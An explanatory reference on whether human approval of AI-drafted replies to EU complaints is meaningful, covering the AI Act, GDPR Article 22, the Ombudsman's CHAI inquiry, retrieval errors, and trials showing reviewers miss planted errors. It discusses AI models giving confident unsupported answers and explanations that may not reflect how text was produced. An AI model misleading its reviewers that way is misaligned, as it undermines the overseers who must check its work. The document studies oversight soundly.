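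None of these duties applies yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the systems listed in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. A system already in service by then generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

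A benefits agency that puts a high-risk drafting tool into service in November 2027 may have more than two and a half years to meet Articles 14 and 26, while an agency that does so in mid-December must comply at once. The first agency could lose its extra time if it changes the tool's design significantly. Suppliers often replace their models, so the agency should find out early whether replacing the underlying language model would count as such a change.

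European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard published that month, on quality management for providers of AI systems. The others were still in development. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard for complying with Article 14.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires organisations to promote AI literacy among staff who use AI tools at work, whether or not the tools are high-risk. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. A one-hour introduction might be enough to comply, but it would not teach a complaint handler to recognise when a draft relies on an outdated directive that the tool retrieved.

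Because so much drafting falls outside the high-risk category, the European Ombudsman proposed that the Commission adopt a voluntary code applying some or all of the Act's requirements to tools that support complaint handling. She also suggested that it consider extending to these tools the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies must carry out before using a high-risk system. Commission officials had told her that a cost-risk analysis would determine which requirements to apply to systems that are not high-risk. That approach is defensible for a spell-checker but harder to defend for a tool that drafts refusals, because the office saves the cost of oversight while the complainant bears most of the risk.

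### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law, but each requires safeguards for the person. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 contains the equivalent rule for the EU institutions.

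A decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 even if an official signs the reply. Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If somebody routinely applies automatically generated results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision is still automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

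In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in legal protection, since the bank could not explain the calculation and the agency would not have had to.

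The reasoning in SCHUFA is somewhat hard to apply to drafting. Suppose a national authority uses software to write its rulings on foreign diplomas, and an official signs nearly all of them unchanged. The physiotherapist could argue that the official draws strongly on the draft, and that the real decision came earlier, when the software wrote "refused". But SCHUFA concerned a score that one company calculated about a person's future behaviour and sold to another, whereas a draft gives reasons that an official in the same authority can check. The judgment did not settle how the rule applies to such drafts. To be safe, an authority should be able to show that its officials do more than sign the drafts.

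The rule probably matters less for the Commission's replies to infringement complaints, because these replies do not decide the complainant's legal position. It would matter more for a benefits office or licensing authority that drafts decisions on internal appeals.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision, and the government may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

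The British test is easier to find than its EU counterpart and requires much the same of the reviewer, but failing it usually has less serious consequences. The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except in cases that involve sensitive data such as health data, while the EU prohibits them, with exceptions. If the human involvement in a British office's decision turns out to be nominal, the office must therefore usually offer information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. An EU office in the same position may have had no legal basis for taking the decision this way. Neither test sets a minimum time for review.

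### The dispute over the Commission's safeguards

The European Ombudsman opened her inquiry in March 2024 with a letter, *How the European Commission decides on and uses artificial intelligence*, which quotes the Commission's description of CHAI as helping handlers deal with complaints "in shorter timespans". The Commission bases its case for human control on source links, staff responsibility and approval by superiors, all of which give the handler a chance to correct a draft.

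The European Ombudsman answered that such an opportunity may not be enough, and that decision makers must not "merely rubberstamp" what AI systems propose. She wanted the Commission to train staff to examine output critically, and to make clear in its internal procedures that it encourages them to depart from the system's suggestions in specific cases. She added that departures allow administrative practice to change and improve, which matters for a tool that works partly from old replies.

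The European Commission told the Ombudsman that staff should explain and document deviations from established practices, to ensure consistency and impartiality in the use of AI tools. This is a normal rule for a large administration, but combined with CHAI it could discourage staff from correcting drafts. A draft assembled from past replies will usually follow established practice, so a handler who accepts it has nothing to explain, while one who thinks the practice is wrong has to write a justification. An office that wants real review should ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither.

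In her closing note, the Ombudsman also objected to the whole arrangement. She argued that the people monitoring a system cannot be expected to repeat all of its reasoning, because they would lose the time it saved. If she is right, an office cannot check drafts fully and still have a faster process.

Drafting software saves time on some parts of a reply but little on others. Finding the provision that sets the physiotherapist's deadline may take half an hour, but confirming it takes a minute once the directive is open at the right article, so the software saves time there without weakening the check. It saves little time on deciding whether the file contains something that changes the answer, or whether the Commission should pursue the case, because the handler can only settle those questions by reading the file. An honest estimate of the time saved would count only work that is quick to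 check, such as finding the provision.

The European Ombudsman then asked whether using a strong enough tool would amount to delegating power. She cited EU case law from a 2014 judgment on the powers of the EU's financial markets authority. Under that case law, an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review against objective criteria, and may not delegate a discretionary power that involves policy choices. She suggested that institutions ask whether the tasks they give to AI meet these conditions, given that such systems are not entirely predictable or explainable.

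Looking up a deadline would easily meet these conditions, but deciding whether to open proceedings against a member state would not, because the Commission has wide discretion there. A draft that proposes closing the physiotherapist's case because it is not a priority comes close to exercising that discretion, even though an official signs it.

A good reply to this argument is that the case law concerns powers that legislation gives to another body, and software is not a body. Heads of unit have always signed letters that junior colleagues drafted, and nobody calls that unlawful delegation. But a head of unit can ask a colleague why he recommended closing the case, and his answer will tell her something about how he reached that recommendation. A language model asked the same question will produce a plausible explanation that may not describe how it produced the text. The comparison with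 a junior colleague therefore holds only if the official works out the reasons for herself. The Ombudsman raised delegation as a question for the future and did not accuse the Commission of it.

The Commission maintained that it could introduce such tools without consulting anyone outside. The Ombudsman replied that the public should have a say before powerful tools begin to influence decisions, and pointed to Finnish experience suggesting that the legislature may need to set the conditions for automation. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the current Ombudsman mentions a later, related inquiry by the office into the use of AI by outside experts who assess bids for EU funding.

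### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticises the reliance on human reviewers more broadly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies requiring human oversight. He argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial tools. An agency can point to the official who reviews the output instead of showing that its tool is suitable, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

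The Commission's answers about CHAI illustrate the risk. It told the Ombudsman that staff would check each draft for equal treatment, proportionality and legal accuracy. One handler must therefore guard against at least three kinds of failure, in a process meant to save her time. If she misses one, the Commission can truthfully say that its procedure required her to check for it.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that justification before the tool goes into use. These requirements would shift the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution, though Green does not propose removing the human reviewer.

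His argument applies less directly to complaint replies than to many of the tools he had in mind. An official shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot look up the correct answer, but a complaint handler can check a deadline stated in a draft against the directive. Review of drafts should therefore work better, at least for statements of law and fact, though this still needs to be tested. The AI Act also avoids part of the problem, because a provider cannot remove a system from Annex III just by having a person sign off on its output. His criticism applies more to data protection law, where meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

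Another response is to build distrust of the reviewer into the institution. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that overseers may themselves be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and that the rules should provide for checks on them. This accepts much of Green's diagnosis while keeping individual review. It is the more practical position for a complaints office, because somebody has to take responsibility for the letter anyway. The office can give that person the conditions she needs to review drafts properly, then check whether she does.

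### A test with five parts

Based on the rules and arguments above, human control of a draft is meaningful if the approver has the competence, time, information and authority to change it, and uses them. Strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another. An expert who is short of time can overlook an important letter in the file, and so can a beginner who has time to read it but does not understand why it matters.

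**Five conditions for meaningful approval (this reference's own synthesis)**

| Condition | What the approver needs | Main basis | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough knowledge of the law and of the tool's typical errors to reach an answer without the draft | AI Act, Article 26(2) | She cannot explain the reply without quoting it |
| Time | Enough time to read the complaint and open the sources | The duty of care; no express rule in the AI Act | The target leaves less time than the reading takes |
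| Information | The original complaint, the full file and the law in force | *Tetra Laval*; the data protection guidelines | She sees only the passages that the software selected |
| Authority | Power to rewrite or reject the draft without a penalty for doing so | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Only departures from the draft need a justification |
| Actual use | A real examination of each draft, with corrections where they are needed | The Ombudsman's closing note; the data protection guidelines | The office knows who signed but not what she checked |

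The last condition is the hardest to establish. A handler who changes nothing may be careless, or the drafts may be good. Frequent changes also prove little if most of them only affect the wording. To see whether handlers notice errors, the office needs to include drafts it already knows are wrong.

Under this test, the European Commission's 2024 plans for CHAI covered competence through training, and information through links and access to the source documents. Staff had formal authority over the text, but the plans made no commitment about the time they would have. On actual use, the Commission said the pilot would assess the tool's transparency and veracity, which evaluates the software rather than the people checking it.

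An office with two levels of approval must also decide whose approval has to pass the test. The superior has authority and usually competence, but she may see only the finished letter and have thirty others to sign. If the handler relies on her to catch errors, and she relies on the handler to have read the file, two signatures can offer less protection than one. The simplest solution is to require the handler to meet all five conditions and give the superior a narrower task she has time for, such as comparing the reasons for a refusal with the original documents.

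## Finding the sources and writing the draft

How hard a draft is to check depends partly on how the software produced it. For each complaint, a tool like CHAI searches a collection prepared beforehand, not the whole of EU law, and passes a few extracts to a language model, which writes the draft from them. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps seldom remove them.

### What CHAI searches

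The European Commission listed the possible sources for CHAI in a footnote to its 2024 reply to the Ombudsman. They include the judgments of the EU courts and EUR-Lex, the database of EU legislation. The list also includes the Regulated Professions Database, which shows the professions each country regulates, and TRIS, which contains draft technical rules that member states have notified to the Commission. Two more sources are questions from the European Parliament and replies to enquiries sent to SOLVIT, a network of national offices that helps people when an authority in another EU country disregards their rights. The remaining source is the Commission's own closed complaints, from January 2014 to December 2023.

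These sources differ in authority. A SOLVIT reply is informal advice on one person's problem, an answer to a parliamentary question gives the Commission's position on a particular date, and a member state may never adopt a rule it has notified. The list also leaves out the file on the complaint the handler is answering, so the facts of the physiotherapist's case, such as when her file became complete, must come from her letter or from documents the handler adds.

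### From documents to a ranked list

The Commission did not describe how CHAI's search works, but semantic search software generally starts by extracting plain text from web pages and PDF files and labelling each document with its date, type and country. Somebody also has to choose the right version of each document. The consolidated text of *Directive 2005/36/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) lists four corrections from 2007 to 2015 that are missing from the directive as first printed. The UK's legislation website has a copy of Article 51, *Procedure for the mutual recognition of professional qualifications*, but has applied no amendments to it since 31 December 2020. An office that collected its sources through a general web search could easily load that copy.

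The software then cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole directive covers too many subjects to match one question well. A cut can separate a rule from its exception. For example, Article 51(2) sets a three-month limit in one sentence and allows an extra month in the next. If the cut falls between them, the search may return the limit without the extension. Cutting only at the end of an article or letting the passages overlap makes this less likely.

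Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The complaint, or a question that the handler types, becomes a vector in the same way. The software compares the two by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

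Here q is the vector of the complaint and p the vector of a passage. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which means the texts have little in common.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers and the complaint's vector is (2, 1, 2). Article 51(2) has the vector (2, 2, 1), so the top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, the bottom is 3 × 3 = 9, and the score is 0.89. An old reply about a late decision on a diploma, with the vector (6, 2, 3), scores 20/21, or 0.95. A notified technical rule on lifts, with the vector (2, −2, −1), scores 0. The software ranks all the passages by score and keeps the best ones, for example the top ten.

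The old reply ranks above the law in this invented example, and the same may well happen in practice, because an applicant's letter resembles other correspondence more than it resembles a directive. The score also reflects a passage's topic, not its accuracy, so two replies that differ only in whether they give the deadline as three or twelve months would score nearly the same. An office can reduce the problem by labelling sources by authority and by always passing on the legal provision with any reply that cites it. Combining semantic search with ordinary word search also helps, because word search is better at finding an exact article number.

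### The deadline that the search should find

Under Article 51, the authority must acknowledge an application within a month and tell the applicant about any missing document. It must decide within three months of the date she submitted her complete file. It can take an extra month only in cases under Chapters I and II of the directive's title on establishment, which covers permanent work in another country. Physiotherapists have so far come under the general system in Chapter I. The automatic recognition in Chapter III does not cover them, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law.

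The authority therefore had at most four months. It confirmed within a month of the physiotherapist's application that her file was complete, so the limit expired four to five months after she applied. After seven months, the authority is two to three months late. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that some authorities exceed the directive's time limit, and that some demand more documents and carry out more checks than it allows.

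Other time limits apply to the European Professional Card, an electronic procedure also open to physiotherapists, according to the Danish Patient Safety Authority's *European Professional Card*. Under the rules described in the European Union's *European Professional Card*, the home country has up to a month to check and forward the application. The host country then has at most three months (two months plus two extensions of two weeks), or two months for nurses and pharmacists with automatic recognition. A passage about the card uses many of the same words as the physiotherapist's complaint, so the search will probably rank it high. But these limits matter only if she applied through the card, and the European Court of Auditors found that citizens and authorities had not used it widely.

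### What the search finds and what it misses

Suppose a complete reply to the physiotherapist needs eight passages from the collection. The software passes ten to the model, including six of those eight. Recall is the share of needed passages that the search found, here 6/8, or 75%. Precision is the share of selected passages that the reply needs, here 6/10, or 60%.

The four unnecessary passages are two on the European Professional Card, one on another country's rules for nurses, and an old reply that counts the deadline from the wrong date. The two missing passages matter more. One is Article 51(3), which allows an applicant to appeal under national law if the authority fails to decide in time. The other explains that a national court can, under certain conditions, order a state to pay damages for a breach of EU law. Although recall is 75%, the draft would leave out the part of the answer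 most useful to the physiotherapist, which is where she might get the decision and compensation she asked for.

If the software selects twenty passages, it may find all eight relevant ones. Recall then rises to 100%, but precision falls to 40%, and the model has twelve unnecessary passages from which it could take a wrong deadline. In her closing note, the European Ombudsman suggested that a voluntary code for such tools could require them to consider all relevant information in individual cases. No search that selects a fixed number of passages can guarantee this. An office can measure how close its search comes, but recall takes more work to measure than precision because someone who knows the law must first list what the search should have found.

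Searching separately for each issue finds more of the relevant passages. The vector for a whole letter mostly reflects its main subject, so one sentence about lost wages in a three-page letter about a diploma hardly affects it. The European Commission's plan to have CHAI produce separate suggestions for each issue suits this approach, provided that somebody has identified all the issues. The results will also depend on the handlers' queries, as the Commission acknowledged, so two handlers could get different passages for the same complaint.

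### Writing the text and attaching the links

The language model receives an instruction, the complaint and the selected passages, and then writes the reply. The instruction usually tells it to rely only on the passages, but it can still draw on its training data. The finished text does not show which statements came from which source. If Article 51(3) is not among the passages, the model may leave out appeals, or it may add a sentence about them from its training data. That sentence could be correct, or it could name a court that has no jurisdiction.

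Developers commonly attach source links in one of two ways. The software can number the passages and have the model write a number after each sentence, but the model may write the wrong number. Or a separate program can look for the passage closest in meaning to each finished sentence. This method tends to find a passage on the same subject, even one that contradicts the sentence, because a passage that says "three months" gets a similar score to one that says "twelve months". A link therefore shows only that the software matched a sentence to a passage, and the handler still has to read both.

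Invented references are easier to prevent. Before the handler sees the draft, the software can look up every case number and article in an official database and remove or mark those that don't exist. The lookup won't detect when the draft cites a real judgment for something the court did not decide.

### How an old mistake returns

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that CHAI ensures consistency between similar complaints by letting staff reuse previous replies. This consistency is useful if the previous replies were correct, but a complaint can close without anyone having tested whether the reply was correct, for example because the complainant did not answer the warning letter.

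Suppose a handler wrote in 2018 that the three months run from the authority's confirmation that the file is complete, when they run from the day the applicant submitted it. Colleagues copied the sentence in 2020 and 2022. In 2024 a lawyer noticed the mistake, and all later replies are correct. A collection that ends in December 2023 contains the three wrong replies and none of the correct ones. All three would score as close matches for a complaint about a late decision, and the model's input would contain the same wrong rule three times.

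The physiotherapist would suffer little harm, because the authority is late on either calculation. But another applicant might submit a complete file, receive the confirmation a month later, and complain after four and a half months. The authority's time would have run out after four months at the latest. A draft based on the old replies would state that the authority still had two weeks.

New law causes a similar problem. On 26 November 2026 the EU published Delegated Directive 2026/2055, which sets up a common training framework for physiotherapists (InfoEUROPA, *Directiva Marco común de formación para fisioterapeutas*, 2026). In a draft from May, the European Commission (2026) said that countries could notify their qualifications within six months of the directive's entry into force, for possible inclusion in a later act. Other member states would generally have to automatically recognise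 the qualifications covered.

No complaint closed by December 2023 can reflect this framework. The framework may also change the deadline, because Article 51 allows the extra month only in cases under Chapters I and II, and common training frameworks are in a separate chapter. An old reply that correctly gave a physiotherapist's authority four months could therefore be wrong for a colleague whose diploma comes under the new rules. EUR-Lex contains the new directive, but CHAI would find it only if somebody had updated its copy, and even then old replies could take the ten places instead. More changes may follow, as a package on labour mobility from September aims to cut recognition times from over a year to a few months, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Mobilità dei lavoratori* (2026).

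The fixed end date does have one advantage, since CHAI cannot learn from replies it helped to write. If the Commission added new replies automatically, an error that a handler missed in one draft would become a source for the next. A better arrangement is to update legislation and case law continuously but add past replies only after a lawyer has checked them. Handlers also need a way to mark an old reply as wrong, and the office should then search for copies of the incorrect sentence.

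### Errors by the step that causes them

An office that sorts errors by cause knows what to repair. A better language model, for example, does not help if the search never finds the right provision. The examples in the table are invented.

**Six kinds of error in a draft**

| Error | Step that causes it | Example in the physiotherapist's case | Remedy at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source not found | Cutting or ranking the passages | The draft omits the appeal under Article 51(3) | Search for each issue separately; test recall on complaints with known answers |
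| Source out of date | Preparing the collection | An old reply takes the place of the new rules on training | Update the law; withdraw replies that rely on superseded rules |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Labelling or ranking | The draft gives the time limit for appeals in a different member state | Filter national sources by country before ranking |
| Link that does not support the sentence | Attaching links | A sentence on Article 51 links to a page about the European Professional Card | Compare each sentence with its passage automatically and mark doubtful pairs |
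| Invented reference | Writing | The draft cites a judgment on late diplomas that no court gave | Look up every reference in an official database |
| Point left unanswered | Listing the issues, or writing | The draft does not mention compensation | List the issues first and match each one to a paragraph |

Using law from the wrong jurisdiction is a particular risk for the Commission. The directive sets the same deadline for every member state, but each country has its own courts and time limits for appeals. A sentence that was correct in a letter about Austria may be wrong in an otherwise identical letter about Portugal.

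The same fault in a draft can have different causes. If the draft leaves out the right to appeal, the office needs to know whether Article 51(3) was among the ten passages given to the model. If it was, the model failed to use it when writing the draft. If it was not, either the search missed the article or the collection did not contain it. The software should therefore keep a list of the passages it gave the model for each draft.

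### How often models make these errors

Three benchmarks from 2026 each test part of this chain on questions close to public administration. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models in German for Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer. Each model received the text it needed, so the results concern the writing and not the search. The models answered 4,710 questions on Wikipedia articles, 72 on public administration documents and 129 on three German laws, for which they received the full text of the law. Another model, GPT-4o Mini, divided each answer into separate claims and checked whether the supplied text supported them.

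The supplied text supported 81% of the claims on average for large models, 76% for medium-sized ones and 61% for small ones. Across all models, the figure was 76% for both the Wikipedia articles and the administrative documents, but only 54% for the laws. Some of the other 46% of statements about the laws may have been correct, because GPT-4o Mini scored strictly, looking for nearly literal matches and marking down even correct paraphrases and logical conclusions. The gap still suggests that long legal texts are harder for models to use, although the strict scoring may account for part of it, because legal wording is likely to be paraphrased. One small model, Qwen3 4B, ranked first on the administrative questions and 20th on the laws. An office should therefore test a model on its own legal questions before choosing it.

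*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer without any supplied text, which is relevant to drafting when the search finds nothing useful. The researchers used a language model to generate 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the British government's website. Eleven models then answered 7,355 of the questions, except for the ChatGPT models, which answered a sample of 500. The score combines precision, the share of a model's claims that the reference answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer and capped at 1. If a draft makes twelve claims, six of them supported, and the reference answer contains eight facts, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the combined score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

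Without example answers to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. The variation between answers is more worrying than the averages. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but its average was only 0.81, so a minority must have scored very badly. A handler who has seen twenty good drafts from such a model has little reason to expect a bad one. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions, and one answered them all.

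The scores are probably somewhat too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the best model on average, made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers, which averaged only about 500 characters. To score 0.87, it must typically have received credit for more supported claims than there were facts supporting them. This kind of recall can reach 1 even if the answer omits a fact, because several claims can rest on the same fact. The benchmark is therefore of limited use for detecting unanswered points.

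Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), researchers at the City of Amsterdam and two universities, tested whether models indicate when they cannot answer a question. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, they wrote 530 Dutch prompts with the help of language models and checked them by hand. Some prompts had false premises, some lacked necessary information, and some asked for information the model might have only in outdated form. Similar problems arise in complaints. The physiotherapist assumes that the Commission can obtain compensation for her, and another complainant may not mention when his file became complete.

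GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested on factual knowledge (0.76) but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of these prompts. The older GPT-4o did so on 43%. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave them no documents to search, so either model might do better in a drafting tool. Samson and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may reward confident answers, but they did not test this explanation.

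For drafting, a model that leaves a gap when it lacks an answer is often better than one that can answer slightly more questions but fills every gap with a guess, because the handler can see where something is missing. Suppose two models each lack the correct answer to 10 questions out of 100. If one guesses on 60% of those questions and the other on 10%, the first gives six wrong answers and the second gives one.

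An earlier generation of legal research tools still made errors even though they searched a legal database before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. These figures describe products from 2024 and should not guide a purchase today, but the study's distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful.

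Modest error rates at each step can add up to many faulty letters. Suppose the search finds the passage needed for a point 90% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time. The draft then gets 81% of its points right. If every reply has four points and the errors are independent, only 43% of drafts are right on all four. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult complaints, as the spread in the results of Majithia and colleagues suggests. More drafts would then be entirely correct, and the faulty ones would contain more errors on average. To find out how many of its drafts contain a material error, an office must therefore count the faulty drafts instead of averaging over statements. It can do this with its own completed complaints if it first removes the original replies from the search collection.

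## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

An office needs to know how many of its drafts are faulty and how many of those its handlers will catch. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted errors in AI-drafted replies to complaints and tested whether officials found them. The closest evidence comes from doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients. Researchers have also tested lawyers and civil servants, though on tasks less like reviewing replies to complaints.

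### Doctors reviewing replies to patients

More than 100 American health systems already use generative AI to help with the messages patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-generated replies. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the 18 replies contained errors.

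One reply had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the four faulty drafts. The detection rate, the share of faulty drafts in which the reviewer finds and corrects the error, was therefore about one third. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the child. One physician corrected all four drafts.

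Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since about two thirds missed the errors, roughly a quarter must have changed something else and left the error in. An office that treated every edited draft as reviewed would have counted these as successful reviews.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 75% safe to use. The researchers suggest that the good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, since 14 of the 18 contained no planted error.

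Physicians surprisingly caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which compares human and automated checking of clinical notes. Most missed the error about vaccination, which anyone could have checked against current guidance, as well as the one about ketoacidosis, which takes clinical judgement to recognise. Being able to look up an answer helps less than one might hope, because reviewers look things up when they doubt them, and a well-written sentence with a plausible number gives them little reason for doubt.

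The experiment included only 80 reviews of faulty drafts, so the true detection rate for such errors could easily be a quarter or two fifths. It also had no comparison group that wrote replies without AI. Some physicians might have missed the child's illness when writing from scratch too, so the results show how well physicians correct drafts, but not whether drafts make their replies worse.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

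A randomised trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance, can provide the missing comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from the summer of 2025, in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference works. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

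Three assessors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. These scores appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If so, the loss on the three faulty cases would be about 23 points, twice the overall gap of 11.6. The loss was probably larger still for physicians who read the faulty advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

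Every participant had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Most offices are likely to give their complaint handlers much less training, and even this course did not prevent the harm. Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial cannot show how much.

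In a larger trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with six recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six again contained errors. Physicians who saw warning cues about the reliability of the advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Both groups received the faulty advice, so the trial shows that the way advice is presented affects scores, but not how much the errors lowered them.

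*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved without any. An office should therefore not assume that a bad draft only wastes the handler's time, since she might have reached the right answer without it.

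Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A head of unit who signs letters written by a trusted colleague has presumably always run the same risk, but drafting software increases the number of letters affected.

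### Advice with source links

The Commission relies heavily on source links as a safeguard for CHAI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how such links affect professional judgement. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval-augmented tool, with the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

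With the tool, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was also right more often when most raters saw support in at least one linked passage (92.9% of the time) than when they did not (65.8%).

Physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought the passages supported a wrong one from CORA. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage supported it. No passage could really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that the physicians did not reliably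 notice when that evidence was missing.

A link in a complaint draft can fail in the same way. Suppose the draft reply to the physiotherapist gives the authority's deadline as two months plus two possible extensions of two weeks, and links to a page on the European Professional Card. The page is official and contains those figures, but she did not apply through the card. A handler who opens the link may well be more confident in the wrong deadline than if the draft had no link.

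The published counts also allow a rough comparison with Biro and colleagues. Physicians began with a wrong answer 215 times, and CORA was right in 171 of those cases, so both were wrong in the other 44. Adding the 48 decisions above gives 92 in which CORA was wrong. The physician ended with the right answer in 31 of them, about one third, as in the portal experiment. The match is probably a coincidence, since the tasks were so different. But the rate depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Physicians who began with the right answer resisted the wrong advice 65% of the time, while those who began with a wrong answer had no correct answer of their own to keep.

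The figures on links come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw a persuasive passage. Physicians who were unsure of their answers may have been quicker both to see support in a passage and to change their minds, in which case the passage did not cause the change. The test also encouraged checking more than office work does. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and nobody could continue without rating every passage, whereas a complaint handler with a queue can leave the links unopened.

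### How far experience protects

The best-known experiment on automation bias among experts predates most work on language models. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

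Sánchez reports that radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Moderate experience therefore made little difference, while long experience more than doubled the share rated correctly. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong.

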